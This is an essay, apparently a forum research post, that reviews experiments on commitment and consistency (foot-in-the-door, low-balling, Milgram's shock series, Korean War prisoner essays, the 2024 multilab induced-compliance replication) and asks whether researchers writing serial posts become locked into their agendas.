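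The severe group's ratings totaled 195.3 on average, compared with 171.1 for the mild group and 166.7 for the control group. (The control group's two subtotals add up to 170.1, so one of the printed figures is wrong, but the discrepancy makes little difference.) The gap between severe and mild is a g of about 0.7. That is larger than the average foot-in-the-door effect, but it comes from only 21 women per group. The mild initiation had almost no effect, so a little trouble does not seem to be enough to raise the ratings.

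Aronson and Mills explained the result by cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory that people feel discomfort when two of their thoughts clash and change one of them to relieve it. A woman who has just embarrassed herself to join a group doesn't want to think the group is worthless, so she decides it is rather interesting. Cialdini writes that the women convinced themselves the group was extremely valuable, but they rated it 11.5 out of 15 on average, compared with 9.8 from women who had gone through no initiation. His retellings tend to exaggerate the original findings, and he is among the later writers who report that nearly every homeowner in the 1966 study agreed to the first request.

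Later work gives the finding some support. Cialdini reports experiments in which women who received stronger electric shocks on joining a group liked it more. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated Aronson and Mills's 1959 study with 70 people and gave about half of them a reward for completing the initiation. The effect of severity depended on the reward, so effort alone doesn't determine how much people come to like a group. Cialdini also reports that among 54 tribal cultures, those with the harshest initiations had the most solidarity. But closely knit groups may be better able to impose harsh initiations, an ambiguity that Aronson and Mills designed their experiment to avoid.

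These experiments measure opinions minutes after the event. Aronson and Mills did not test whether the women would have come to the next meeting. The effort in their study also had nothing to do with the merits of the group, whereas an author who spends weeks on a technical post is studying the idea she will later judge. If she likes the idea more at the end, the reason may be that she learned something about it.

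Effort is also the condition that later accounts leave out. Knowledge@W. P. Carey's *The gentle science of persuasion, part four*, a 2007 article from Cialdini's own university based on interviews with him, lists only active, public and voluntary commitments. Isenberg and Brauer discuss the same three. The article may omit effort only to simplify the account for managers, but given what Dillard and colleagues found about effort, it is the right condition to drop from an account of compliance.

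### Choosing freely

Cialdini argues that people take responsibility for an act when they think they chose it without strong outside pressure. A big reward or a serious threat gives them an excuse not to. He thinks this explains why college fraternities that do charity work almost never count it towards their brutal initiations, although plenty of charity work is unpleasant enough. A new member who suffered for a good cause could tell himself that he did it for the cause. Without that excuse, he has to conclude that he wanted to join very much.

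Jonathan Freedman, co-author of the 1966 foot-in-the-door paper, ran the main experiment and published it as *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). He showed five toys to boys aged about seven to nine. An expensive battery-powered robot was by far the most attractive, and he told each boy that it was wrong to play with it. He warned 22 of them that he would be very angry and would have to do something about it if they did. He made no such threat to another 22. He then left the room and watched through a one-way mirror. Only one boy in each group touched the robot.

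About six weeks later a young woman took the boys back to the room one at a time for a drawing test, without mentioning Freedman. While she marked the test, she let each boy play with whatever he liked. Of those who played with a toy, 77% of the threatened boys chose the robot, compared with 33% of the others. In groups of this size, that is a difference of about nine boys, too many to attribute to chance.

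Cialdini concludes that the unthreatened boys had come to believe they didn't want the robot, but he reports no evidence of what they believed. A simpler explanation may be that the threatened boys learned that the rule mattered only because Freedman would be angry, so they stopped following it when he was gone, while the others kept obeying a rule about what was wrong. A boy could follow that rule and still want the robot as much as ever. Neither group had a free choice in the ordinary sense, since an adult had told all the boys what not to do. Freedman varied only how much outside pressure they could see.

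The evidence that pressure matters is fairly good for compliance. Isenberg and Brauer report that people who agree to a small request are more likely to comply with a larger one if the requester told them they were free to refuse the first. The foot-in-the-door effect is also weaker after an incentive. The evidence for belief has got worse. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment with almost 5,000 participants, in which students wrote an essay against their own views. Explicitly giving them the freedom to refuse made no difference to how far their attitudes shifted. This is a serious problem for Cialdini, because he ranks free choice as the most important condition and says that the lasting change is in belief.

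### Putting the conditions together

That ranking doesn't come from comparing the conditions directly. Each of the four experiments set out to vary one condition, and Cialdini describes none that varied all four together. Testing every combination would take 16 groups, or about 600 people at the group size typical of foot-in-the-door experiments. Without a similar experiment, nobody can say whether the conditions' effects add up, whether one condition makes the others redundant, or whether free choice outweighs the rest.

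The conditions that make a commitment bind can conflict. In the Iowa energy project, every household that an interviewer asked to save natural gas agreed to try, but they used as much that winter as neighbours nobody had contacted. Comparable households who were also told that a newspaper would name them as public-spirited citizens used 12.2% less in the first month. The publicity exposed their promise to others, which should strengthen it, but it was also a reward, which should weaken it. Cialdini thinks it kept people from feeling that the decision was fully their own. An author whose posts earn her a reputation is in the same position, and we can't tell from his account which effect will be larger.

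### Pledges outside the laboratory

The Iowa households who promised and then did nothing show that a promise does not always change behaviour. Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment and Behavior Change*, meta-analysed studies in which people committed to environmentally friendly behaviour. They found that commitments work across different kinds of behaviour, though they acknowledge at the start that the results are mixed. Katzev and Wang (1994), in *Can Commitment Change Behavior?*, had reached a similar view after reviewing work on energy use, recycling and bus travel, with the clearest evidence in resource conservation.

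Field results vary widely. When Steven Sherman asked people in Bloomington, Indiana, to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting for the American Cancer Society, many said yes, and volunteering rose by 700% when the society called a few days later. The size of that percentage depends on how few people volunteer without first making a prediction. The 2007 article cites a 1983 Israeli study in which researchers asked half the residents of an apartment complex to sign a petition for a recreation centre for the handicapped. Two weeks later, 92% of those asked to sign gave money to the centre, compared with just over 50% of the other residents. The article attributes the effect to the signature having been active, public and voluntary. But the other residents weren't asked to sign anything, so the comparison can't show that any of those three properties mattered.

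Daniel Howard's experiment in Dallas is smaller in scale but better designed. Callers asked people to let a charity representative visit and sell them cookies, and 18% agreed. In another condition, callers first asked people how they were feeling and waited for an answer. Nearly everyone said they felt fine, and 32% agreed to the visit. In a second study, 33% agreed after being asked how they felt, but only 15% agreed when the caller said he hoped they were well, so friendliness alone doesn't explain the result. Of the people who agreed to a visit, 89% bought cookies, so in at least one case much like the household survey, people did what they said they would.

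All these outcomes are behaviors. The people who pledged to save gas or recycle generally approved of doing so already, and the pledge helped them act on that view. The pledge studies are therefore a reason to expect an author to write more posts if she has announced them, but not to expect her to believe the last one more firmly.

### Who is susceptible

*Influence* describes the pull of consistency as nearly automatic, but Cialdini's later research qualifies this. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) developed the preference-for-consistency scale, a questionnaire that measures how much people want to be consistent, to appear consistent to others, and to have others be consistent. The result that Guadagno and colleagues summarised is based on this scale. That result would account for some of the failed foot-in-the-door experiments, since a sample with many people who don't mind contradicting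 themselves should show little effect.

An author who mainly wants to appear consistent should be freer to change her mind in a private draft than under a post with 50 comments. One who wants to be consistent for her own sake would feel pressure to keep her earlier position in both places. Researchers could easily give the questionnaire to people who write sequences and see whether high scorers retract less, although high scorers might also retract less because they publish more carefully.

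A person's views before the first step may matter as well. In the 2007 article Cialdini says, "You don't create a commitment inside people that they don't already have." He is advising managers to look for their clients' existing values, but the remark is hard to reconcile with his claim in the book that small acts turn prospects into customers and prisoners into collaborators. If the advice is right, a series of posts could strengthen an author's attachment to an agenda but not create it. The blood-donation experiment supports the book's claim, since asking for a decision worked on people who had not yet made up their minds. On that evidence, the author most at risk is a newcomer who publishes an agenda before she has worked out whether she believes it.

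## Commitments that grow over several steps

Almost every foot-in-the-door experiment so far had two steps, whereas a newcomer who publishes an agenda in ten posts takes ten. Isenberg and Brauer note that some commitment strategies use several preparatory acts, and that almost any act relevant to the target request will work, from answering a survey to reading an article. If each act added as much as the first, a long sequence would commit its author far more strongly than the average two-step effect suggests, but if only the first act had an effect, the length of the sequence would make no difference. Few experiments can distinguish these possibilities, and most of those stop at three steps.

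### Two small requests before the large one

Goldman, Creason and McCall (1981) tested what they called a two-feet-in-the-door procedure, which puts a second preparatory request between the small one and the target. The extra request raised agreement more than the ordinary procedure did. Other researchers later found that two preparatory requests work better when both cast the person in the same role. Most sequences of alignment posts meet that condition, since each post casts its author as the defender of the same agenda.

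*Binding communication applied at recycling*, a French study, comes closer to serial posts because binding communication combines a preparatory act with a persuasive message. The study compared an ordinary foot-in-the-door with two double versions, one using weakly committing acts and the other strongly committing ones. Six weeks later, all three groups reported that they had changed how they sorted their waste, and the reported change was larger when people had acted twice and when the acts were more committing. But these were self-reports, and people who have twice gone on record in favour of sorting have more reason to say they sort, whether or not they do.

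Grzyb and Dolinski write in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* that experiments have thoroughly demonstrated the power of multiple requests. They cite two papers, from 1976 and 1981, which is not much support for such a strong claim.

Lionel Souchet and Fabien Girandola, who studied the double foot-in-the-door in the context of energy saving, later worked with two colleagues to re-examine the "but you are free" technique, in which the requester reminds people that they may refuse. In *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023), they judged only seven studies to have a low risk of bias, and those seven showed no reliable effect (g = 0.11, with a confidence interval from -0.18 to 0.40). This weakens the earlier evidence that the reminder makes people more compliant. The research on double requests is smaller, and there is no obvious reason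 why it should be sounder.

Self-perception would explain how steps might add up, since each favour would make a person surer that she is helpful and so more willing to agree next time. Donald Gorassini and James Olson (1995) tested both links in the same people, and Dolinski (2016) describes the result in *Techniques of Social Influence*. After a small favour, people rated themselves as more altruistic than the control group did and were more willing to give up time for a long experiment. But those who had come to see themselves as altruists were no more likely to agree than the control group. This is hard to reconcile with Burger and Guadagno's third study, in which self-ratings followed the same pattern as agreement.

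Dolinski still prefers the self-perception explanation to its rivals, but he points out that participants hear dozens of other requests in the two weeks between the first request and the second. They refuse some of these, and each refusal ought to undo a little of what they learned about themselves by agreeing to the first. The objection has less force for a serial author. If she posts every few days, she returns to the last instalment each time she writes a new one, so she has less time to learn anything different about herself.

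### Small increments in Milgram's shock series

The most famous long chain of escalating steps in psychology is the shock series in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. Each volunteer thought he was helping with a study of learning and memory. Whenever a "learner" in another room gave a wrong answer, the volunteer had to press the next switch on a panel, which supposedly delivered a shock 15 volts stronger than the one before. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In one version, 26 of the 40 participants continued to the highest level, two steps beyond the label "Danger: severe shock" (Smith, 2017, *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing*).

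Steven Gilbert (1981) argued that so many people obeyed partly because the shocks increased gradually. The first shock is trivial, and each later one is barely worse than the last, so no switch stands out as the point where a decent person would stop. A volunteer who refuses at 165 volts also has to explain, at least to himself, why 150 volts was acceptable.

The argument carries over rather well to a series of posts. The author never has to accept the whole agenda in a single post. If a critic's objection to post eight applies equally to post seven, the author can't accept it without admitting that post seven was wrong too, and perhaps post three. This would be a stronger source of lock-in than anything in the 1966 experiments, where a woman could refuse the household search without having to regret answering questions about soap.

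But Milgram's result doesn't show how much the increments mattered. The people who reached the top had all worked through the same series, with an experimenter in the room telling them to go on. The Polish participants, 90% of whom pressed the highest switch available, also got there by steps. An obvious test is to start some people at a severe shock, say 150 volts, and see whether more of them refuse. Grzyb and Dolinski made this comparison and, citing their own 2016 work, wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated Gilbert's interpretation empirically. The question was still open in 2020, when they published two studies testing the hypothesis in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience*.

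### Gradual and abrupt cheating

Experiments on dishonesty have compared gradual and abrupt increases in temptation, with conflicting results. *The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four studies in which people had several rounds of chances to behave unethically. Those whose temptations increased gradually behaved worse than those who suddenly met a large one. The team explained this by moral disengagement, in which people find reasons why their usual standards do not apply. A small lapse needs only a small excuse, which people can then reuse for a larger lapse.

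Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, found the reverse. In their four experiments, people were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when they could do so right away than when they had first engaged in milder corruption. The payoffs were the same either way. People may find one bad act easier to excuse than several, or the minor acts may make them notice that their behavior is getting worse.

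The two sets of studies used different games and different acts, so the second doesn't refute the first. Together, though, they rule out a general law that small steps take people further than one large step. For a researcher, taking one large step would mean publishing the whole agenda as a single long document. This evidence doesn't show that she would be freer to abandon it than if she had published the same text in ten parts.

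Neither set of studies requires anyone to press the person at each step, and the same is true of Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues' *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (2016). Participants advised a partner about how much money was in a glass jar, and could profit by misleading him. Their lies grew over the session when lying served their own interests. Most sequences get written the same way, with no one asking the author to go further. But the participants may have lied more because they learned that lying had no consequences. Most authors on the Alignment Forum don't learn that about bad arguments, because readers are quick to point them out.

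### Deciding first and learning the cost later

*Low-ball procedure for producing compliance* (Cialdini, Cacioppo and colleagues, 1978) describes three experiments that tested low-balling on university students. Low-balling is the car dealers' trick of raising the price after the customer has decided to buy.

In the first experiment, the researchers invited students to take part in a psychology study that began at seven in the morning. They told the control group the time at the outset, but told the others only after they had agreed, and then asked them to confirm. Seven of the 29 control students turned up, compared with 18 of the 34 who had agreed before learning the time. Dolinski reports that 31% of the control group and 56% of the other group had said they would come, or about 9 and 19 students. So nearly all the students who confirmed after learning the time kept their word, although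 they had a good excuse not to.

In the second experiment, which was very small, students agreed to display charity posters in their rooms and then learned that they would have to collect them from downstairs within the hour. Six of ten collected them, compared with two of the ten who had known this from the start.

The third experiment tested whether low-balling depends on people feeling that they chose freely. Students chose between two studies, and the duller one appeared to be worth two course credits instead of one. Most chose it. The experimenters then said there had been a mistake and both studies were worth one credit. Of these 48 students, 29 stayed with the duller study, while only 15 of 48 chose it in a group that knew its true value from the beginning. In a third group, which the experimenters had pushed hard towards the duller study, only about 41% stayed with it. Cialdini and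 his colleagues concluded that low-balling works only on people who feel they have chosen freely. The conclusion is plausible, but if the third group also had 48 students, the difference between free and pressured choice is about nine people, which chance could just about explain.

*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) pooled 19 published studies, in which 53.7% of people complied after a low-ball, compared with 32.6% of those who heard the full terms at the outset. The correlation is .21, slightly higher than the .17 that Dillard and colleagues reported for foot-in-the-door under the best conditions. Burger and Caputo added up the participants across studies, which can mislead when the studies differ, but averaging the 19 separate differences gives about 22 percentage points, so this made little difference. A more serious problem is that they searched only for English-language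 articles in academic journals and report no test for publication bias, so the true effect is probably smaller.

Foot-in-the-door can also be combined with other techniques. In Tel Aviv in 1988, researchers asked 335 adults for a fairly long telephone interview on health topics. Both foot-in-the-door and low-balling increased agreement, and combining the two worked better than using either alone.

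### How far the price can rise

The most useful result for serial authors concerns the size of the increase between requests. Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989) asked people for a small donation to the American Cancer Society and, if they agreed, for enough more to bring the total to two dollars. They asked the control group only for the two dollars. Burger and Caputo report the share of each group of 37 or 38 people that gave the full amount.

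| First request | Increase in cost | Gave two dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | by a third | 40.5% |
| $1.00 | doubled | 18.9% |
| $0.50 | quadrupled | 10.8% |
| $2.00 (control group) | none | 26.3% |

A modest increase helped, while larger ones seem to have put people off. Burger and Caputo then looked at all the studies whose costs could be expressed as a ratio. In the five where the cost rose by half or more, 27.6% of people complied after the low-ball, compared with 35.5% in the control groups. These five included all four published studies that found no benefit. Burger and Caputo suggest that a big increase may strike people as a trick and provoke reactance, or may exceed what the first price led them to consider reasonable.

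This pattern rests on few people, and the differences are not statistically significant on either side. If it is right, though, it limits what low-balling can do to a researcher, because the work an ambitious agenda requires often exceeds the first estimate by much more than half. A mathematical obstacle that doubles the work in one week should make her stop and reconsider, but ten small delays that add up to the same increase might not. That would be Gilbert's argument applied to effort instead of electric shocks. A low-ball study with several stages could easily test it, but the 19 studies increase what they ask of participants only once.

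### Why low-balling resembles an agenda

In a foot-in-the-door experiment, the second request is for something new, and the person knows how big it is when she answers. A researcher who announces a sequence, by contrast, commits to an approach when she knows little about its difficulties. She later learns that the central proof doesn't go through, or that the approach needs an assumption most of her readers reject. Nobody asks her for a larger favour, but the work she has already decided to do becomes harder.

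Low-ball experiments also have the right control group for detecting stepwise lock-in. Both groups know the full terms, but only the treated group has made an earlier decision, so any difference between them comes from that decision. Foot-in-the-door experiments also isolate the effect of an earlier act, but they measure it on a different decision.

In one respect, the comparison makes the argument for lock-in look stronger than it is. Low-balled students had done none of the work when they learned what they had really agreed to, so all of it was still ahead of them. An author who learns that her agenda is harder than she thought may already have done half the work, and finishing can be sensible even if starting would not have been. An observer who sees her continue can't tell whether she is locked in or has judged that the remaining work is worth doing.

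Low-balling may also depend on having made a commitment to another person. Kiesler's theory of commitment, which the 1978 team adopted, holds that people who freely begin to pursue a goal feel obliged to continue. But Burger and Petty (1981) found that the effect shrank or disappeared when a different person made the second, more demanding request, which suggests that people feel obliged to the requester more than to the task. They also found that people complied more when the requester had not let them carry out the original request, presumably because they still felt obliged to him. In Burger and Cornelius (2003), people who were interrupted before they could say yes to the original terms later agreed less often than those who had said yes aloud.

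An author's readers are the nearest thing she has to a requester. If low-balling works through obligation to other people, its effect should be strongest when she has announced posts that she hasn't yet written, and it should fade once she has delivered them. An author who never announces what comes next would be at little risk from it, even if she writes twenty posts. The 1966 household survey is weak evidence against this account, since women who had answered the questions agreed to the later request more often than women who had only promised to answer them.

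Joule, Gouilloux and Weber (1989) tested what happens when the original reason for a decision goes away. They promised students 30 francs for an interesting experiment on emotion, told them on arrival that it was cancelled, and offered them a dull, unpaid memory test instead. Dolinski reports that three times as many agreed as in a control group offered the memory test directly. The students had already travelled to the laboratory, so staying took less effort than coming would have taken the control group. Still, a researcher whose first thesis fails may well drift into a related project for much the same reasons.

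The Iowa energy project lasted longer. After a month of saving gas, the households who expected to see their names in the newspaper received a letter saying that the publicity was off. According to Cialdini, they saved even more for the rest of the winter, 15.5%. He takes this as proof that the commitment had found new supports. It may have, but by then the families had also seen their gas bills fall and discovered that a cooler house was bearable, which are good reasons to continue. The study measured gas use, so it can't show whether the families had changed their minds about conservation or had only formed a habit.

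### Essays in the Korean War camps

Cialdini's best example of a long chain of written statements comes from the camps where Chinese forces held American prisoners during the Korean War. In his account, an interrogator would first ask a prisoner to agree that the United States is not perfect. Next he might ask for a list of its faults, then for a signature under the list. Later the prisoner would read the list aloud in a discussion group and expand it into an essay. The Chinese might then broadcast the essay, with his name, to the rest of the camp and to American forces in South Korea. The prisoner would find that he had become a collaborator and adjust his view of himself to fit.

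Apart from its setting, this case most resembles a sequence. The prisoner signed a series of statements, each a little stronger than the last, in support of a view he had initially opposed.

Edgar Schein, a US Army psychologist, interviewed prisoners as they came home in 1953. His *The Chinese Indoctrination Program for Prisoners of War* (1956), one of Cialdini's main sources, describes the same pacing, from trivial demands to serious ones. Schein writes that the captors also insisted that each man respond in speech or writing. A prisoner who refused to write his own answer to a political question had to copy one out of a notebook, which must have seemed harmless.

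Schein gives much more weight to other conditions in the camps than to small steps. The Chinese separated officers and sergeants from their men so that no one could organise resistance. They recruited informers, which made prisoners afraid to confide in each other, and tended to hold back letters from home unless the news was bad. Food, medicine and small privileges depended on cooperation. These were powerful inducements, because more than a third of the roughly 7,100 American prisoners died in captivity, most of them in the first year. A man in those conditions might sign almost anything, so his signature is weak evidence that small steps led him to it.

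Cialdini points out that the prizes in the prison camps' essay contests were deliberately small, a few cigarettes or some fruit, so that a man could not tell himself he had written for the prize. But cigarettes and fruit were worth a good deal to hungry men with nothing to trade. Cialdini also holds that a commitment binds only if the person feels he made it freely, and it is hard to believe that a prisoner felt this way when he knew his captors controlled the food.

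Schein judged that the programme had obtained considerable collaboration but had converted very few men. Of the more than 4,400 Americans who survived captivity, 21 refused to go home when the war ended. Some of them had reason to fear punishment for what they had done in the camps, and most later left China. Refusing to go home is an extreme test of conversion, however, and Cialdini cites subtler changes. Henry Segal, a psychiatrist who examined returning prisoners, found that many disliked the Chinese Communists but praised what they had done for China, or thought communism would suit Asia but not America.

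These men had spent up to three years hearing one side of the argument from people who controlled their mail. That alone could account for a moderate change of opinion. To isolate the effect of writing essays, Schein or Segal would have needed to compare men who wrote them with otherwise similar men in the same camp who did not, and the men who refused to write were unlikely to be similar.

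## Experiments on writing and posting one's own views

In induced-compliance experiments, psychologists get people to argue in writing for something they oppose, then measure what those people think of it. These experiments make the comparison that nobody could make in the Korean War camps, though with university students. Writing such an argument is closer to writing a blog post than putting up a lawn sign is, because the participant has to produce reasons. The experiments also measure belief, which foot-in-the-door experiments almost never do.

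### From a dull task to an essay

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, started from two studies by Janis and King. People who had to improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with moved towards that view, and Festinger and Carlsmith noted that they moved further than people who only heard the speech. If this holds for forum posts, an author may persuade herself more than she persuades her readers.

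Festinger and Carlsmith tested whether the amount people are paid to say something they don't believe affects how far they come to believe it. Students did a boring task, and the experimenters then paid some of them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant that it was interesting. On a scale from -5 to +5, students paid one dollar later rated the task 1.35 on average, those paid twenty rated it -0.05, and a control group who told no lie rated it -0.45. Festinger and Carlsmith attributed the difference to cognitive dissonance. They argued that twenty dollars was enough to justify a small lie but one dollar wasn't, so the students paid one dollar relieved their discomfort by deciding that the task had been rather interesting.

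On his blog, Heino applied the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible given the number of people and the rating scale. He found that a quarter of the averages in the paper's main table are impossible, and he thinks careless reporting is the most likely cause. The three enjoyment ratings behind the famous result do pass this test. With 20 people per group giving whole-number answers, every average has to be a multiple of 0.05, and all three are. The result still comes from small groups, though.

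Later researchers mostly varied the freedom to refuse rather than the money. In the standard version, participants write essays against their own views. The experimenter reminds half of them that they may decline and tells the other half to begin. Dissonance theory predicts that only the first half will change their minds much, because the others can blame the experimenter. Croyle and Cooper (1983) found this with an essay in favour of banning alcohol on campus. The effect was very large (d = 2.40, on the same scale as g), but each group had only ten people.

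### Thirty-nine laboratories and a tuition increase

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated Croyle and Cooper's experiment with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Their results counted against Cialdini's emphasis on free choice.

At 37 of the laboratories, the topic was a substantial rise in tuition fees. Bergen used harder exams instead, and a university in Tehran used classes at six in the morning. The students read that a university committee was considering the change, had already collected arguments against it, and now wanted arguments in favour. They had three to five minutes to type at most three short paragraphs, which would supposedly go straight to the committee. In the high-choice group, the experimenter reminded students that taking part was voluntary, asked for their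 agreement, and gave them a form to sign. In the low-choice group, the experimenter told them to start. A third group also had a free choice, but wrote about other matters that a future committee might look into.

Most of the students had rated the policy online from 1 to 9 at least a week before, and all of them rated it again straight after writing. Croyle and Cooper had also measured attitudes beforehand, but many later studies didn't and inferred changes of mind from differences between groups.

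| Group | Felt free to refuse | Support before | Support after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay for the policy, high choice | 6.50 | 1.60 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| Essay for the policy, low choice | 4.44 | 1.66 | 2.66 | 0.97 |
| Neutral essay, high choice | 6.91 | 1.62 | 2.14 | 0.47 |

(The ratings after writing include some students who gave no earlier rating, so the columns don't subtract exactly.)

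The reminder made students feel much freer to refuse, but it didn't measurably change their opinions. The difference between the high-choice and low-choice groups was d = -0.03, and the confidence interval extends only to 0.04 in the direction the theory predicts, which is less than a tenth of a point on the 9-point scale. Vaidis and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.20, so a small sample can't explain the result.

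Writing the essay did change opinions by itself. Students who had argued for the fee rise were more favourable to it than a neutral group who had written about something else (d = 0.26 for the final ratings and 0.31 for the change since the first rating). The effect did not differ significantly between laboratories. In their textbook chapter, Buttlar and colleagues describe a shift of about one point on the 9-point scale, but the neutral group shifted about half as much, perhaps because those students had also just read that a committee was taking the idea seriously. The essay itself therefore accounts for roughly half a point, and the average essay-writer still firmly opposed higher fees at the end.

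Older results look stronger than they should because researchers usually excluded participants who disobeyed the instructions, for instance by slipping in an argument for their own side. Such participants could make up about 20% of the people who wrote against their own view, and they are likely to have the strongest opinions and be the hardest to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues kept them in the main analysis. Excluding them raised the effect of writing from 0.26 to 0.31, and the reminder still made no difference. The team did exclude one laboratory, at a university in Oman, where 40 students, more than half of those eligible, would not write the essay.

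### Why the essay changed anything

Three explanations are available, and they have different consequences for somebody who writes posts.

If dissonance theory is right, the students should have felt uncomfortable about what they had written, and they did. On a 5-point scale, those who wrote for the fee rise rated themselves 2.6 or 2.7 for feeling conflicted, compared with 1.9 in the neutral group. But the students who felt most conflicted ended up less favourable to the policy, the opposite of what we would expect if discomfort was driving the change. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the strongest opponents may have felt the most conflicted and also changed their views the least.

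Self-perception theory says that the students looked at their own essays and inferred that they must be less opposed than they had thought. Vaidis and colleagues argue that the students' discomfort counts against this, since the theory doesn't account for it. I would put more weight on the reminder, since a student can feel bad about an essay and still draw conclusions from it. By the theory, students whom the experimenter told to write should have learned little about themselves, because they had an outside reason for writing, but they changed their minds as much as the others did.

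The remaining explanation is self-persuasion, in which people find a position more reasonable because they have thought of reasons for it. Whether students were ordered to write would then make no difference, because they would think of the same reasons either way. Self-persuasion fits the data best, and it also fits Janis and King's improvised speeches. Vaidis and colleagues say they can't rule it out, and they cite work suggesting that it happens most when the arguments come easily.

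If self-persuasion is the right explanation, the arguments people write change their beliefs, and some of that change may be justified. There are decent arguments for higher fees, and a student who had never considered any of them should become a little more favourable to the increase. But these students looked for arguments on only one side, as instructed, and anyone who forgets this will overrate her case. An alignment researcher who drafts a post in favour of her approach runs the same risk. Cialdini would expect her to be more vulnerable because she chose her topic freely, but this now looks doubtful.

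The experiment differs greatly from the situation of someone writing a sequence, who already believes what she is writing. Croyle and Cooper had a group who argued for their own side, but Vaidis and colleagues replaced it with the neutral essay, partly because writing in favour of one's own attitude may strengthen it. That was sensible for testing dissonance, but it means the largest experiment on writing and belief left out the group that most resembles her. The students also wrote for five minutes about something they had rated once before, and nobody asked them again a week later or watched what they did.

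### The argument about the failed replication

Defenders of the older findings have objected mainly to the low-choice group. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that students in this group rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44, close to the middle of the scale and higher than in most earlier studies. If the students felt moderately free, they may have felt dissonance too, and the experiment would have compared two versions of the same condition.

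Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by how free students said they felt, rather than by what the experimenter had told them. Students who argued against their own view moved towards it only if they reported a high degree of choice. Pauer and colleagues take this as support for the original theory. They suggest that the standard reminder may no longer work as it did, because modern laboratories tell everyone that participation is voluntary and people are used to giving consent, for example to browser cookies.

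Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. Nine earlier studies had reported even higher feelings of freedom in their low-choice groups, and their researchers had still taken the results as support for dissonance theory. The reanalysis found only a correlation, which other differences between students may explain. A student who cares strongly about tuition fees may feel she has little choice about arguing for higher ones, and she will also be hard to persuade. Someone who generally feels in control of her life may find it easier both to say no and to change her mind. The reanalysis also found the opposite relation in the neutral group, where students who felt freer ended up less favourable. Dissonance theory doesn't obviously explain that.

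I think Sleegers and colleagues have the stronger argument. The reminder raised the feeling of freedom by two points on a 9-point scale, and if that feeling drives opinions, they should have moved at least slightly. Choice may still have an all-or-nothing effect that a moderate feeling of freedom is enough to trigger, in which case the experiment would not show how people with no choice at all respond. But that matters little here, since hardly anyone who writes on the Alignment Forum is ordered to.

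Other objections concerned masks during the pandemic, the length of the essays, and a short filler task that came before the essay. Sleegers and colleagues replied to the last objection that if a filler task can eliminate dissonance, nobody should expect to find it in ordinary life, where people are always in the middle of doing something.

Vaidis and colleagues' most damaging evidence comes from 104 earlier studies in which researchers varied how much choice people had and asked them to write against their own views. The average group had fewer than 17 people, none of the studies was preregistered, and only two had made their data public. The list includes a paper by Bator and Cialdini (2006), whose second study divided 131 people among 12 groups. With 17 people per group, a study would have only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Vaidis and colleagues found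 for writing, and the observed difference would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations to reach significance. Chapanis and Chapanis had complained in 1964 that well-designed studies were rare in this area.

Before the replication, two meta-analyses of induced compliance had put the average effect at 0.81 and 0.51. Both drew on many published experiments, but their averages did not predict what 39 laboratories would find when they varied choice. This is a reason to trust the 0.44 for foot-in-the-door somewhat less than its confidence interval suggests. Foot-in-the-door experiments used groups about twice as large, which helps, but the two literatures date from the same decades and were shaped by the same publication practices.

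### Writing for an audience

The students in the replication expected a committee to read their arguments but did not publish them under their own names. Baumeister and Tice (1984) tested whether public exposure changes the effect of such an essay. The study had only ten or eleven people per group, which is too few to learn much.

A 2008 experiment by Amy Gonzales and Jeffrey Hancock came closer to posting on a forum. They asked people to present themselves as either extraverted or introverted, some on a blog that others could read and the rest in a private text. Afterwards, the bloggers described themselves as more like the personality they had presented, while the private writers did not show the same change. Gonzales and Hancock called the bloggers' change "identity shift". In a follow-up experiment, Joseph Walther and colleagues found that giving the writer feedback strengthened the shift.

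Both experiments measured self-description, specifically how outgoing a person thinks she is, and most people can find evidence either way in their own past week. A claim about whether a training method will produce honest AI systems is less open to interpretation, and an author can be wrong about it in ways that other people will point out. Identity shift seems most likely to carry over to how an author sees herself. After six posts and a few friendly comment threads, she may think of herself as the person who works on this approach, and that could affect what she works on next even if her confidence in the approach never changes. The result for private writers also fits poorly with Deutsch and Gerard's finding that students stuck to their answers just as firmly when they had thrown away the sheet.

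Publicly supporting a cause does not always lead people to do more for it. Kristofferson, White and Peloza studied small displays of support, such as wearing a ribbon or joining a Facebook group, and found that public displays made people less helpful later, while private ones made them more helpful. They explain this by two motives. A public display can easily satisfy the wish to look good to others, while a private display brings to mind the wish to act in line with one's own values. When people were thinking about how well the cause matched their values, public displays no longer reduced later help in the same way.

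These studies measured later action, so they bear on what an author does next but not on her beliefs. On this account, a researcher who gets a lot of praise for an introductory post might feel that she has done her part, and one would expect to see abandoned sequences with a confident first instalment and no third. But writing a technical post takes far more effort than wearing a ribbon, and its author tends to care about the subject already, which is the condition under which public display reduced later action least. I therefore expect this effect to matter more for people who announce an agenda than for those who have written half of it.

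### Using information that comes later

None of these experiments tests the central part of lock-in, which is what a person does with evidence that arrives after she has taken a position. The economists Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann did test this. In their experiments, people estimated a quantity and received useful information about it. Those who had to state an estimate before getting the information used it less in their final answers than those who did not.

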